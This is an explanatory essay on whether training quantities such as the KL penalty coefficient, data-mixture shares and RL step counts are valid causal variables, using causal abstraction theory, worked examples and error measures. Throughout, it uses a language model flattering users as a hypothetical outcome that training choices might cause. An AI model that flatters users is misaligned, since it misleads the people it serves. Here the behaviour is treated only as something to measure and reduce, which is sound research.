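# Measuring whether training variables such as KL penalty, data mixture and RL steps are valid causal variables

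## What it takes for a training quantity to be a cause

Training a language model adjusts billions of numerical weights over many thousands of small updates. Almost nobody explains the finished model's behaviour through these individual updates. People instead cite a few summary quantities, such as how heavily the developer penalised drift from an earlier model, what share of the training data was computer code, and how many steps of reinforcement learning the run lasted. These are causal explanations because people act on them. A developer who believes that a weak penalty made a model flatter its users will strengthen the penalty next time. Such a belief is safe when a causal model with a few coarse variables produces the same results as the detailed process it summarises. Causal abstraction, a body of theory from statistics, philosophy and computer science, studies when this condition holds.

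A standard example is total blood cholesterol, which doctors once treated as an important variable in heart disease. Researchers assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it, but their trials contradicted each other. Raising total cholesterol lowered the rate of heart disease in some trials and increased it in others. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) attribute the conflict to the variable itself. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, and according to the medical consensus they cite, LDL harms the heart while HDL protects it. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can therefore raise the total equally but have opposite effects on the risk of heart disease.

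Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, put invented numbers on the story:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

"Set the total to medium" can be carried out in two ways here. One leaves the patient with a 10% risk of heart disease and the other with an 80% risk. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. In their imaginary population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. A researcher who only observed the people with a medium total would find heart disease in about 61% of them, which doesn't match the risk under either diet.

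A randomised trial does not remove the variable's ambiguity. If a trial used one drug to move everyone to a medium total, it would produce a single estimate, and its data would not show that a second drug with the same effect on the total would have produced a very different one. According to Spirtes and Scheines, the honest options are to report the whole range (10% to 80%), to assign probabilities to the different implementations and average, or to say "can't tell".

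They also change the numbers so that the risk of heart disease is 10%, 30% or 80% for low, medium or high total cholesterol, whatever the mix of HDL and LDL. Manipulating total cholesterol then has a determinate effect on heart disease, but still not on a second disease that depends on HDL alone. So whether a summary variable works as a cause depends on the outcome, and a training quantity might have a determinate effect on answer length but not on honesty.

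### The training quantities

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The data mixture is the share of that text that comes from each source, such as 60% web pages, 25% code and 15% books. Later stages of training also have data mixtures.

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning comes afterwards. The model, now called the policy, generates answers to a batch of prompts. A reward function scores each answer, and an optimiser changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. One pass through this loop is an RL step, but some codebases count batches of answers and others count weight updates, and a single batch may be used for several updates.

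Left alone, this loop can push a policy towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before RL began. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ is the KL penalty coefficient. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To compute it here, one samples answers from the policy and averages the log of the ratio between the probability that the policy gives each answer and the probability that the reference gives it.

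Two policies can have the same KL divergence from the reference and behave in opposite ways, much like the two diets. In an invented example, users assert something false, and the reference policy agrees with them half the time and corrects them half the time. One trained policy agrees 90% of the time, and another corrects them 90% of the time. For both, the KL divergence from the reference is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37.

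### A training run as a causal model

The formal tool is the structural causal model. In the definition that Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, use, it has exogenous variables, which come from outside the model and have a probability distribution, and endogenous variables, each of which has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and some exogenous noise. A toy version for RL fine-tuning could read:

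$$\beta = h(B), \quad N = k(B), \quad D = f(\beta, N, U_D), \quad Y = g(D, N, U_Y).$$

Here $B$ is the team's budget, $N$ is the number of RL steps, $D$ is the KL distance between the finished policy and its reference, and $Y$ is how often the model flatters users on some test. The $U$ terms stand for the random seed, the batch order and other factors nobody controls. A context is one complete assignment of values to the exogenous variables, such as a particular budget, seed and batch order. Given a context, the equations determine the values of all the other variables.

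An intervention replaces an equation with a constant. Under $\mathrm{do}(\beta = 0.1)$, the first equation becomes $\beta = 0.1$ and the other three stay the same. This differs from searching a company's archive for past runs with $\beta = 0.1$. If rich teams tend to choose weak penalties and also train for longer, the archived runs with $\beta = 0.1$ will be long, and their flattery rate will partly reflect their length.

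$D$ is a macro-variable: one number that summarises billions of weights. A detailed model of the same run would have those weights in it, update by update, along with every batch and the internal state of the optimiser. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, give a strict criterion for when detailed states may share a value of a macro-variable. States $i_1$ and $i_2$ belong together only if forcing the system into either one gives the same probability for every detailed outcome $j$:

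$$P(j \mid \mathrm{man}(i_1)) = P(j \mid \mathrm{man}(i_2)) \quad \text{for all } j.$$

"Man" denotes a manipulation of the detailed state. In the paper's simulated neuroscience experiment, an image with a horizontal bar and no vertical one triggers a pulse of neural activity with probability 0.8, wherever the bar is. "Contains only a horizontal bar" therefore qualifies as a value of a macro-variable. Developers use the usual training quantities because they already appear in a configuration file or on a monitoring dashboard, and nobody chose them by this criterion.

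The coefficient $\beta$ is a training setting, which the developer fixes directly in a configuration file. The KL distance $D$ is a training state, which results from training, so developers can measure it during the run but cannot set it directly. To bring a run to a KL distance of 0.37, a developer might weaken the penalty, train for longer, raise the learning rate or change the reward, and each method may produce a different model. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) makes the same point with a room thermometer. Someone could make it show a given temperature at noon by holding a lighter next to it, taping the needle in place, or replacing it with a digital one that rounds to whole degrees, and all three interventions would be written as $\mathrm{do}(T = t)$.

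Settings are probably safer than states, but they can be ambiguous too, because a name in a script may cover more than one procedure. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) describes training experiments in which some older scripts were labelled "RL" but ran direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers and usually has no loop of fresh sampling and scoring. Anyone who pooled runs by that label and counted their "RL steps" would have added together steps of different kinds.

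Training a model on a set of documents can mean different treatments, depending on when the model sees the documents and how many times. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) discusses privacy research in which a finished model is fine-tuned on some documents for several passes, as a substitute for pretraining on them once, which takes more compute. More passes increase the leakage of private data, while a model typically forgets what it saw once, early in pretraining. The substitute therefore tends to overstate how much a pretrained model leaks. The paper classes this as a problem of construct validity, which concerns whether an experiment's treatment is the one the research question was about.

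Whether a training quantity is a sound causal variable depends on which interventions the coarse model has to cover. Rubenstein and colleagues make the list of allowed interventions part of the model itself, and they call a coarse model an "exact transformation" of the detailed one only if the two match under every intervention on the list. Rischel and Weichwald note that if doctors only prescribe diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, replacing the two with their total loses less accuracy than if doctors might prescribe any diet. By the same reasoning (an inference, since neither paper is about training), $\beta$ could be a sound causal variable for a laboratory that varies it inside one unchanging pipeline, but stop being one when the laboratory switches to another reward function.

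### Two runs with the same value

The test for a training quantity is then whether two runs that reach the same value in different ways produce the same behaviour. Epidemiologists call this requirement treatment variation irrelevance.

Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, work out what happens when it fails in a linear model. Their examples are aggregates such as years of education and gross domestic product, but the algebra carries over to, say, the share of code in a data mixture. Let that share be the sum of a Python share and a C share, and let each extra point of Python change some behaviour score by $b_1$ and each extra point of C by $b_2$. A developer who adds one point of code, a fraction $d$ of it Python, changes the score by

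$$d\,b_1 + (1-d)\,b_2.$$

With $b_1 = 2$ and $b_2 = -2$, the effect of one more point of code can be anything from $-2$ to $2$, depending on $d$. The effect is independent of $d$ only when $b_1 = b_2$. Tsao and colleagues argue that every causal claim about an aggregate presupposes some distribution over the ways of carrying out the intervention, though people generally don't state it. Real training effects are unlikely to be this linear, so the effect can depend on how the intervention is carried out in more ways than this example shows.

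This problem is distinct from the familiar one of mistaking correlation for causation, although the two often occur together. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) isolates the familiar one. The researchers trained small neural networks on strings from random automata, simple machines that emit a symbol each time they move from one state to another, and measured how a network's error on a symbol depends on how often the symbol occurs in the training data. The automata generated some of the corpora freely. For the others, the researchers altered the sampling to set how many times the symbol occurred. With automata of 50 states and 10 symbols, error fell as the count rose when the researchers set the count. In the freely generated corpora, error first rose, to a peak near 250 occurrences, and then fell, because the automata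 that naturally produce few occurrences of a symbol were easier to learn. Someone who saw only this correlation would have concluded that, at low counts, more examples do harm.

The intervention removes that confounding but not the ambiguity. A corpus with exactly 100 occurrences of a symbol can have them concentrated in a handful of strings or spread over a hundred, and Snæbjarnarson and colleagues' sampler draws among these arrangements with the probabilities implied by the automaton. Each point on their causal curve is therefore an average over arrangements. They also ran a second intervention, which fixes how many strings contain the target at least once, and in one case study the curves had a different shape. This may be weak evidence that arrangement matters, since the two interventions count different things.

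Judging whether two implementations give "the same" result also requires an estimate of seed noise. Runs that differ only in their random seed already behave somewhat differently, so a gap between implementations means little until someone compares it with that variation. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) lacks this comparison. The study ran one fine-tuning recipe, for a 596-million-parameter model that answers clinical questions, on different software stacks and found residual differences such as 0.134%. It used one run per implementation and the same seed throughout, and the paper acknowledges that calling the differences "small" is therefore a judgement rather than a measurement.

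### Direct applications so far

As of late 2026, no preprint appears to compute an abstraction error (a number for how far a coarse causal model departs from the detailed one) for a training variable, though unpublished work inside AI companies may do so. The measures themselves are well developed. Méloux and colleagues tried more than thirty candidate measures on ten simulated systems, including a gas of particles, a predator–prey population and a 1970s microprocessor. None of the systems is a training run. One is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, but a compiler wrote its weights directly.

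Several papers do closely related work. *Rewriting History* (2025) gives a method for altering a property of the pretraining data and comparing the resulting model with the original, but does not claim that the altered property is the only cause. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2022) treats hyperparameters, such as the choice of optimiser, as treatments in the medical sense, and warns that retraining a network for every possible value takes too much compute. König and colleagues define the effect of a treatment $a$ on an outcome $y$ relative to a particular training recipe $\psi$, as $\mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset) \mid \psi]$, where $\emptyset$ means leaving the recipe unchanged.

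Studies of this kind measure the size of an effect. Measuring an abstraction error requires a further experiment, in which researchers carry out the same nominal intervention in several ways and check whether a single coarse prediction fits them all. For KL penalties, data mixtures and RL steps, most of the available evidence on whether one prediction fits comes from experiments that people ran for other reasons.

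## Setting up the two models and testing for an exact match

To check whether one coarse prediction fits every way of carrying out an intervention, researchers need a detailed model, a coarse model and rules for translating between them. Causal abstraction theory specifies the form of these rules, but how to fill them in for a training run has to be inferred.

### Writing down the models

The first step is to list the detailed variables. For RL fine-tuning, these include the numbers in the configuration file, the reward function, the reference policy, the version of the training code, the random seed, every batch of prompts and answers, and the weights and optimiser state after each update. The training program provides the structural equations, since it computes each new set of weights from the old ones, the batch and the settings. Developers usually have to make a change and run the program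 to find out what the detailed model predicts for that intervention.

The next step is to choose the macro-variables and the behaviour they are supposed to predict. Suppose a team wants to use the KL penalty coefficient ($\beta$), the number of RL steps ($N$) and the KL distance ($D$) to explain how often the finished model flatters users ($Y$). $Y$ needs to be defined as exactly as any setting. Its definition should specify the test prompts, how the model samples its answers and the judge that labels an answer as flattery.

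The state map $\tau$ takes a complete detailed state and returns the values of the macro-variables. It copies the value of $\beta$ directly and computes $D$ by comparing the final policy with the reference policy. The final weights determine $D$, but different weights can give the same $D$, as Chalupka and colleagues point out for macro-variables in general.

The intervention map $\omega$ specifies which coarse intervention each detailed intervention counts as. Setting $\beta$ to 0.1 in the configuration file counts as $\mathrm{do}(\beta = 0.1)$. Halting a run when its KL distance reaches 0.37 might count as $\mathrm{do}(D = 0.37)$, and so might weakening the penalty until the finished run ends up at 0.37. Selecting archived runs with a KL distance of 0.37 should not count, because nobody has intervened on them. If a variable is a sum, Tsao and colleagues also require that the intervention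 not change the rule for adding up its components. A team that starts counting web markup as code has changed its definition of the code share, so it can't attribute any later change in behaviour to the old variable.

The last part of the setup is the list of allowed interventions. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe a vote among 99 people, whom a campaign can influence with two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups, and members of each group respond to the advertisements in the same way. A coarse model with only the three group totals and the winner works as long as the campaign can only choose which advertisements to run. If someone could also make voter 3 vote yes, it would be unclear which coarse intervention this corresponds to. A data mixture described by a few percentages has the same limitation, because removing one particular document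 has no coarse counterpart.

Some macro-variables can't move independently of each other. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, give the example of the hours a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else, which must add up to 24. Nobody can exercise more without doing less of something else, so one cannot separate the health effect of exercising more from that of working or sleeping less. The shares in a data mixture have the same problem because they must add up to 100%. An entry in the list such as "raise code to 30%" is incomplete unless it also specifies which sources shrink.

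### Settings that are already single variables

A setting such as $\beta$ is one number in the detailed model, so $\tau$ and $\omega$ copy it. If only $\beta$ is changed, a coarse model containing just $\beta$ and $Y$ can match the detailed one exactly. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that a model without causal loops stays exact when we leave out any variable that no allowed intervention touches. The learning rate, the reward function and the seed then become part of the noise around the effect of $\beta$. The result holds for the current pipeline, with the omitted variables varying as they did before.

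Errors arise when someone also changes a setting that the coarse model omits. If a team doubles all its rewards, training maximises $2\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which is twice $\mathbb{E}[r] - (\beta/2)\,\mathrm{KL}$. This changes the trade-off between reward and drift in the same way as halving $\beta$, although $\beta$ stays the same in the configuration file. A coarse model without a variable for reward scale would predict no change.

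Errors can also arise when different programs use the same name for different quantities. Suppose that one program sums the penalty over all the tokens of an answer while another averages it. For an answer of 200 tokens, $\beta = 0.1$ is then 200 times as strong in the first program as in the second. A detailed model that covers both programs contains two coefficients, which the coarse model merges under one name. Standard causal models cannot reveal this problem, because they assume that the effect of setting a variable does not depend on how it is set. Janzing and Garrido Mejia give the example of reducing traffic on a road. A strict speed limit does so by sending drivers onto other roads, while better public transport does so without this side effect. The remedy for $\beta$ is to restrict the list to one program, or to add the program's version to the coarse model as a variable.

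### Exact transformations

With both models, both maps and the list in place, the test compares two routes. A researcher can carry out a detailed intervention $i$ and summarise the result with $\tau$, or translate $i$ with $\omega$ and ask the coarse model for its prediction. Rubenstein and colleagues call the coarse model an exact transformation of the detailed one if both routes always give the same probability distribution:

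$$\tau\big(P_{\text{detailed}}^{\mathrm{do}(i)}\big) = P_{\text{coarse}}^{\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))} \quad \text{for every allowed } i.$$

To apply $\tau$ to a distribution, we summarise each possible detailed outcome and add up the probabilities of outcomes with the same summary. If two implementations count as the same coarse intervention, the right-hand side is the same for both, so they must produce the same distribution of macro-variables. This formalises the requirement that two runs with the same value behave alike.

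The definition also places two conditions on $\omega$. First, every coarse intervention must have at least one implementation, so that the coarse model never describes an intervention nobody can carry out. Second, $\omega$ must preserve order. If one detailed intervention keeps all the settings of another and sets further variables, the same must hold for their coarse versions.

An example from the paper, recast in terms of training data, shows why order matters. A pipeline always includes one unit of Python and a varying amount of C, and the coarse model records only the total amount of code. Removing the C corresponds to setting code to 1, and removing both the C and the Python corresponds to setting it to 0. All the distributions match, but in the detailed model a developer can remove the C and later the Python as well, while in the coarse model setting code to 0 contradicts setting it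 to 1. The coarse model is therefore wrong about which interventions people can combine.

Exactness is possible even when the components of a variable have different effects. Suppose that the amounts $W_1, \dots, W_n$ of $n$ data sources affect $m$ test scores linearly, and that one more unit of source $j$ raises the score on test $i$ by $A_{ij}$. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that the average amount and the average score form an exact coarse model if each source adds the same total, $a$, to the $m$ scores. One source may help only with arithmetic and another only with spelling. The coarse equation is

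$$\bar{Z} = \frac{an}{m}\,\bar{W} + \text{noise}.$$

(The paper prints the coefficient as $a/m$, but the algebra gives $an/m$, which matches Beckers and Halpern.) The average amount would be a sound cause of the average score but a poor cause of the spelling score. The theorem also depends on limiting the interventions to those that set all the amounts at once, all the scores at once, or both.

### When convenient probabilities hide a difference

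Beckers and Halpern object that an exact transformation can connect models that have little to do with each other. In their extreme example, two unrelated models each have a single context with probability 1, and the only allowed intervention is the empty one, which changes nothing. If $\tau$ maps every state of one model to the state the other is certain to be in, each model counts as an exact transformation of the other.

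A less extreme case could easily arise in training. Suppose that half of a team's base models become flatterers under a weak penalty but not under a strong one, and that the other half do the reverse. If the team picks base models at random, half its runs will produce a flatterer whichever penalty it uses. A coarse model in which $\beta$ has no effect and flattery is a coin flip then matches exactly, even though changing $\beta$ would have reversed the outcome of every run. If the team later draws 90% of its base models from the first group, a weak penalty will produce flatterers in 90% of runs and a strong one in 10%.

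Beckers and Halpern's first repair is to require a match for every probability distribution over the detailed contexts. They call this a uniform transformation, and prove that it is equivalent to a match context by context. There must be a function $\tau_U$ that assigns a coarse context to each detailed context $u$, so that

$$\tau\big(M_{\text{detailed}}(u, i)\big) = M_{\text{coarse}}\big(\tau_U(u), \omega(i)\big)$$

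for every context and every allowed intervention, where $M(u, i)$ is the state that the model reaches in context $u$ under intervention $i$. The coin-flip model fails this test on the first base model anyone tries, since it has to give the same answer for both penalties.

Beckers and Halpern's second repair is to derive $\omega$ from $\tau$, because researchers who can choose $\omega$ freely can pair interventions that don't correspond. For example, suppose $X_2$ copies $X_1$ in model A, while the two are unconnected in model B. If the only allowed intervention in A is to set $X_1$, and the only one in B is to set both variables to the same value, pairing these interventions makes each model a uniform transformation of the other. To derive $\omega$, Beckers and Halpern take all the detailed states in which the intervened variables have their new values, whatever the other variables are, and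 apply $\tau$ to each. If the results are exactly all the coarse states in which some macro-variables have particular values, the detailed intervention counts as setting those macro-variables to those values. Otherwise it has no coarse counterpart. If Python and C are the only two languages, setting Python to 10% and C to 20% fixes the code share at 30%. Setting only Python to 10% allows any code share from 10% upwards, which no single coarse intervention describes.

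A coarse model is a $\tau$-abstraction of the detailed one if it meets the context-by-context condition, its allowed interventions are the ones that this derived $\omega$ produces, and every coarse state and coarse context has at least one detailed counterpart. The last requirement excludes coarse models with extra parts that have no basis in the detailed model.

This definition is very restrictive for training states. Suppose a coarse model contains only the KL distance and the flattery rate. The detailed states with $\beta = 0.1$ formally include every possible set of final weights and every flattery rate, so setting $\beta$ determines neither macro-variable and counts as no intervention, even though it actually changes both. Beckers and Halpern give a similar physical example, where the detailed variables are an object's velocity, height and mass and the coarse ones are its kinetic and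 potential energy. Setting only the mass counts as no intervention, yet it changes both energies. They make the coarse model valid by allowing only interventions that set velocity, height and mass together.

The equivalent for a language model would be to set all the final weights directly. This counts as setting the KL distance, but the abstraction still fails because two sets of weights at the same distance can behave in opposite ways. By this stricter standard, a developer who weakens the penalty until the KL distance reaches 0.37 has intervened on $\beta$, not on the distance. Rubenstein and colleagues' definition is more permissive. The developer may count the procedure as $\mathrm{do}(D = 0.37)$, but has to include this mapping in $\omega$ and then compare the result with those of other procedures given the same label.

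### A worked example: gradient descent on a parabola

Consider a model with a single weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2/2$, a parabola with curvature 1 whose minimum is at zero. The gradient is $w$, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the weight by $1-\eta$. After $T$ steps, the fraction of the original error that remains is

$$Y = \frac{w_T}{w_0} = (1-\eta)^T,$$

where $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. The detailed variables are $\eta$, $T$ and the weights $w_0, \dots, w_T$, and the outcome is $Y$.

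Suppose the number of steps, $T$, is the only macro-variable. Ten steps with a learning rate of 0.1 leave about 35% of the error, while ten steps with a learning rate of 0.01 leave about 90%. Both interventions count as $\mathrm{do}(T = 10)$, for which the coarse model makes only one prediction, so it cannot be exact. If the learning rate is always 0.1, $T$ is a valid variable and the coarse equation $Y = 0.9^T$ is exact.

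A natural improvement is the product of learning rate and steps, $s = \eta T$. Expanding the logarithm of $(1-\eta)^T$ gives

$$Y = e^{-s} \cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{\eta s}{2} - \frac{\eta^2 s}{3} - \cdots\right).$$

The second factor still contains $\eta$, and it approaches 1 only if the learning rate shrinks towards zero while $s$ stays fixed. With $s = 1$, two steps at a learning rate of 0.5 leave 25% of the error, and a hundred steps at 0.01 leave 36.6%, close to the limiting value of 36.8%. The product $s$ is therefore exact only in the limit of small learning rates.

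The order condition restricts the list of interventions here too. If the default learning rate is 0.1, setting $T = 10$ gives $s = 1$. Also setting the learning rate to 0.01 gives $s = 0.1$. This second intervention extends the first in the detailed model but contradicts it in the coarse one. Using $s$ as a variable therefore requires allowing only interventions that set both the learning rate and the number of steps, much like the restriction Beckers and Halpern needed for the energy example.

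In this case, the summary $S = -T\ln(1-\eta)$ is exact at any step size, because $Y = e^{-S}$. It works because the curvature is 1. One step of 0.75 and two steps of 0.5 have the same $S$, and both leave 25% of the error. On a flatter parabola with curvature ½, each step multiplies the weight by $1 - \eta/2$, so the same two procedures leave 62.5% and about 56% of the error. The loss of a real network has different curvatures in a huge number of directions, so no such formula would fit all of them. The product $\eta T$ is less accurate on the first parabola but more general, because in the limit of small steps the remaining error is $e^{-\kappa \eta T}$ for every curvature $\kappa$.

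### Training processes that a few statistics can describe

For some simple networks, researchers have proved that a few summary statistics are enough. This work began in statistical physics. David Saad and Sara Solla's *On-line Learning in Soft Committee Machines* (1995) is an early study of a small "student" network that learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) explains that the student's error on new inputs in such systems is a function of a few overlaps between the student's weight vectors and the teacher's, and among the student's own. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) treats students with more hidden units than the teacher and reduces the overlaps to eight numbers. This was the smallest set the researchers could find for which the equations "close", meaning that the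 numbers' rates of change depend only on the numbers themselves.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, turn closure into a general theorem about stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights from randomly drawn examples. They assume that each step uses one fresh example, independent of all the others, and that the learning rate $\eta$ is constant during the run. The number of weights grows without limit, while the number of summary statistics $u$ stays fixed. Besides some smoothness conditions, the key assumption is closure in the limit: the average change in the statistics, and the size of their random fluctuations, must depend on the weights only through the statistics. The path of the statistics then converges to the solution of

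$$du = h(u)\,dt + \Sigma(u)^{1/2}\,dB,$$

where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps, $h$ is the average drift, $\Sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $B$ is a random walk in continuous time. In causal terms (the translation is not theirs), all starting weights with the same statistics are implementations of one coarse intervention, and the theorem guarantees that they agree in the limit.

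Their simplest example needs two statistics. Each data point is a large $n \times n$ matrix that contains a hidden pattern of strength $\lambda$ under random noise, and SGD tries to recover the pattern. Let $m$ be the overlap between the current estimate and the pattern, and $r^2$ the squared length of the part of the estimate that has nothing to do with it. With a learning rate of $c/n$, the equations are

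$$\frac{dm}{dt} = 4m(\lambda - m^2 - r^2), \qquad \frac{d(r^2)}{dt} = -8(m^2 + r^2)(r^2 - c).$$

The constant $c$ appears in the second equation separately from $t$, so the product of learning rate and steps does not determine the outcome. For two long runs with $\lambda = 0.8$, the same $t$ and some initial overlap, the equations imply that the overlap decays to zero and the run loses the pattern if $c = 1$, but the squared overlap settles near 0.4 if $c = 0.4$. If the learning rate is much smaller than $1/n$, the extra term vanishes and only $t$ matters, as for the parabola.

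Harder tasks need more statistics. Ben Arous and colleagues use seven for a small two-layer network that separates two clusters of points, and 22 for a version of the XOR problem, in which each class consists of two clusters on opposite sides. The result of a run can still be uncertain when the statistics suffice. On the XOR problem, a network that starts from random weights converges to a poor classifier with probability 29/32. For less structured problems, the paper suggests starting with a statistic of interest, such as the loss, and finding which others are needed to close the equations. The same procedure seems sensible for macro-variables of a training run, though for a language model it may not end with a short list.

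Much of the earlier theory assumed that the noise in the data was Gaussian. In *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent*, Gheissari and Jagannath (2025) show that for a broad family of tasks, the average path of the statistics is the same for other kinds of noise with the same mean and variance, provided that the noise is independent across coordinates and that the starting weights and cluster centres are spread thinly over many coordinates. Without that spread, the result can fail. For phase retrieval, which means recovering a hidden vector from measurements that have lost their sign, they construct starting points that have equal statistics in the limit but lead to different paths. Two ways of carrying out the same coarse intervention then have different effects, as with the two diets that raise total cholesterol.

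Even when the weights are well spread, the noise can also matter near a point where the weights don't move on average, because the random fluctuations there can depend on finer features of the data, such as its skew. Random initial weights often lie close to such a point, so a set of statistics may be enough for the main part of training but not for the initial search.

Language-model training breaks several of these assumptions. Developers train on batches, often change the learning rate during a run and generally use optimisers more complicated than plain SGD. In RL fine-tuning the policy generates its own training data, so the examples are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. The theorems show that valid coarse variables can exist for a process with a vast number of weights, but they do not directly support treating the KL distance or the number of RL steps as such variables.

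### The available actions

The list of allowed interventions can determine which of two variables is the cause. Janzing and Garrido Mejia show this with four variables, in which $X_1$ sets $Y_1$, and $Y_2$ sets $X_2$. The macro-variables are the averages $\bar{X}$ and $\bar{Y}$. Someone who can change only $X_1$ and $Y_1$ will find that raising $\bar{X}$ raises $\bar{Y}$, but raising $\bar{Y}$ doesn't change $\bar{X}$. Someone who can change only $X_2$ and $Y_2$ will find the opposite, and both findings are correct for the interventions available.

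They propose defining causal direction in terms of a set of elementary actions. $X$ causes $Y$ if some of the actions change $X$ and preserve the relation between the two, while the rest leave $X$ alone and change the relation. In one of their examples, the two variables are the total food eaten by a hutch of rabbits and the food eaten per rabbit. When food is plentiful, adding rabbits changes the total but not the amount per rabbit, and an appetiser changes both, so the amount per rabbit causes the total. When food is short, adding rabbits changes only the amount per rabbit, while supplying more food changes both, so the total causes the amount per rabbit.

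The number of RL steps and the KL distance can swap roles as cause and effect in the same way, though this application is an inference. If one team stops each run after a fixed number of steps, raising that number usually increases the KL distance, while changing the learning rate alters the distance but not the number of steps. The number of steps is therefore a cause of the distance. Another team might stop each run when the KL distance reaches a target. Raising the target then increases both quantities, while changing the learning rate alters the number of steps but not the final distance. The KL distance is now the cause of the number of steps, even though both teams may use the same model, reward and optimiser. If someone pooled the two teams' runs and fitted one coarse model with an arrow from steps to distance, the arrow would be wrong for the second team's runs.

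A developer could avoid such puzzles by treating only the settings in the configuration file as causes. Janzing and Garrido Mejia discuss this option for a machine with knobs and unknown parts inside. They concede that it is clean, but it gives up on a causal understanding of what happens in the machine. A laboratory that took this approach could still report that a weaker KL penalty made its models flatter users more, but it could not ask whether drift from the reference policy caused the flattery. It would therefore have little basis for predicting the effect of drift from another source, such as a longer run.

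## Choosing how to measure the error

Exact matches will be rare in training, so developers need to measure how large a coarse model's error is. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defines several such measures. All of them compare the same two routes as the test for an exact match, but they combine the errors from many runs in different ways, so the same coarse model can look excellent on one measure and useless on another.

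### From one run to a whole model

The definitions start from a distance $d$ between two coarse states, and researchers have to choose how to measure that distance. Beckers and colleagues give the example of the square root of a weighted sum of squared differences, where each variable's weight reflects how much the researcher cares about it. A team that cares only about flattery can give the flattery rate a weight of 1 and the KL distance a weight of 0, so that $d$ is the gap between the predicted and the actual flattery rate.

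For one context $u$ (a particular seed, batch order and base model) and one allowed detailed intervention $i$, the coarse model misses by

$$e(u,i) = d\Big(\tau\big(M_{\text{detailed}}(u,i)\big),\; M_{\text{coarse}}\big(\tau_U(u), \omega(i)\big)\Big).$$

Nobody knows in advance which value of the coarse model's noise corresponds to which seed, so Beckers and colleagues use the pairing $\tau_U$ that makes the overall error smallest. They use the strict $\omega$ derived from $\tau$, under which weakening the penalty doesn't count as setting the KL distance. They add that the definitions work just as well with looser notions of abstraction. A study of a training state would need one of these looser notions.

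To illustrate the differences, suppose a team's coarse model predicts the flattery rate from $\beta$, which the team can set in its current training program or in an older one. In the current program, the prediction is off by 0.02 for 99 of 100 seeds and by 0.40 for the other. In the older program, it is off by 0.10 for every seed.

The strictest definition takes the largest miss over all interventions and contexts:

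$$\max_{i,\,u}\; e(u,i).$$

The worst-case error here is 0.40, because of a single bad seed. It is zero only if the coarse model is an exact $\tau$-abstraction. A team needs the worst-case error when one bad run would matter, for instance if it wants to promise that no allowed change to $\beta$ can push flattery far above the forecast.

If the detailed contexts have probabilities, one can average over them and keep the worst case only for the interventions:

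$$\max_{i}\; \sum_u P(u)\, e(u,i).$$

The average miss is about 0.024 in the current program and 0.10 in the older one, so the error is the larger of the two, 0.10. This measure suits a team that trains several seeds per setting and wants to know how far off the forecast will typically be, but can't be sure which program its colleagues will use.

Small misses often don't matter at all. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define the probability of a miss of at least some size $\theta$ (they write it as $\beta$, which here already stands for the penalty coefficient):

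$$\max_{i}\; P\big(\{u : e(u,i) \ge \theta\}\big).$$

With $\theta = 0.2$, the invented team gets 1%, so it should expect a flattery rate 20 points above the forecast 1% of the time. This is useful to know if a rate that high would block a release.

All three definitions assume the least favourable implementation, which can be unfair to a coarse model. Setting a room to 70°F could in principle mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan makes this very unlikely. Beckers and colleagues capture such knowledge in an intervention distribution $P(i \mid j)$, the probability that someone who carries out the coarse intervention $j$ does so by means of the detailed intervention $i$. The error is then

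$$\max_{j}\; \sum_u P(u) \sum_{i:\,\omega(i)=j} P(i \mid j)\; e(u,i).$$

If the team uses the current program for 95% of its runs, this error is about 0.028. It measures how well the coarse model works for the team's actual mix of runs, so it can go out of date. If everyone moved to the older program, the error would rise to 0.10 even though neither program had changed.

Some later definitions average over more. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) puts a probability distribution on the detailed interventions, and *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) averages over both interventions and environments, which in training might be different pools of base models. If the average error is zero, the two models match on everything that has positive probability, but they may still differ completely at a value of $\beta$ that the distribution leaves out.

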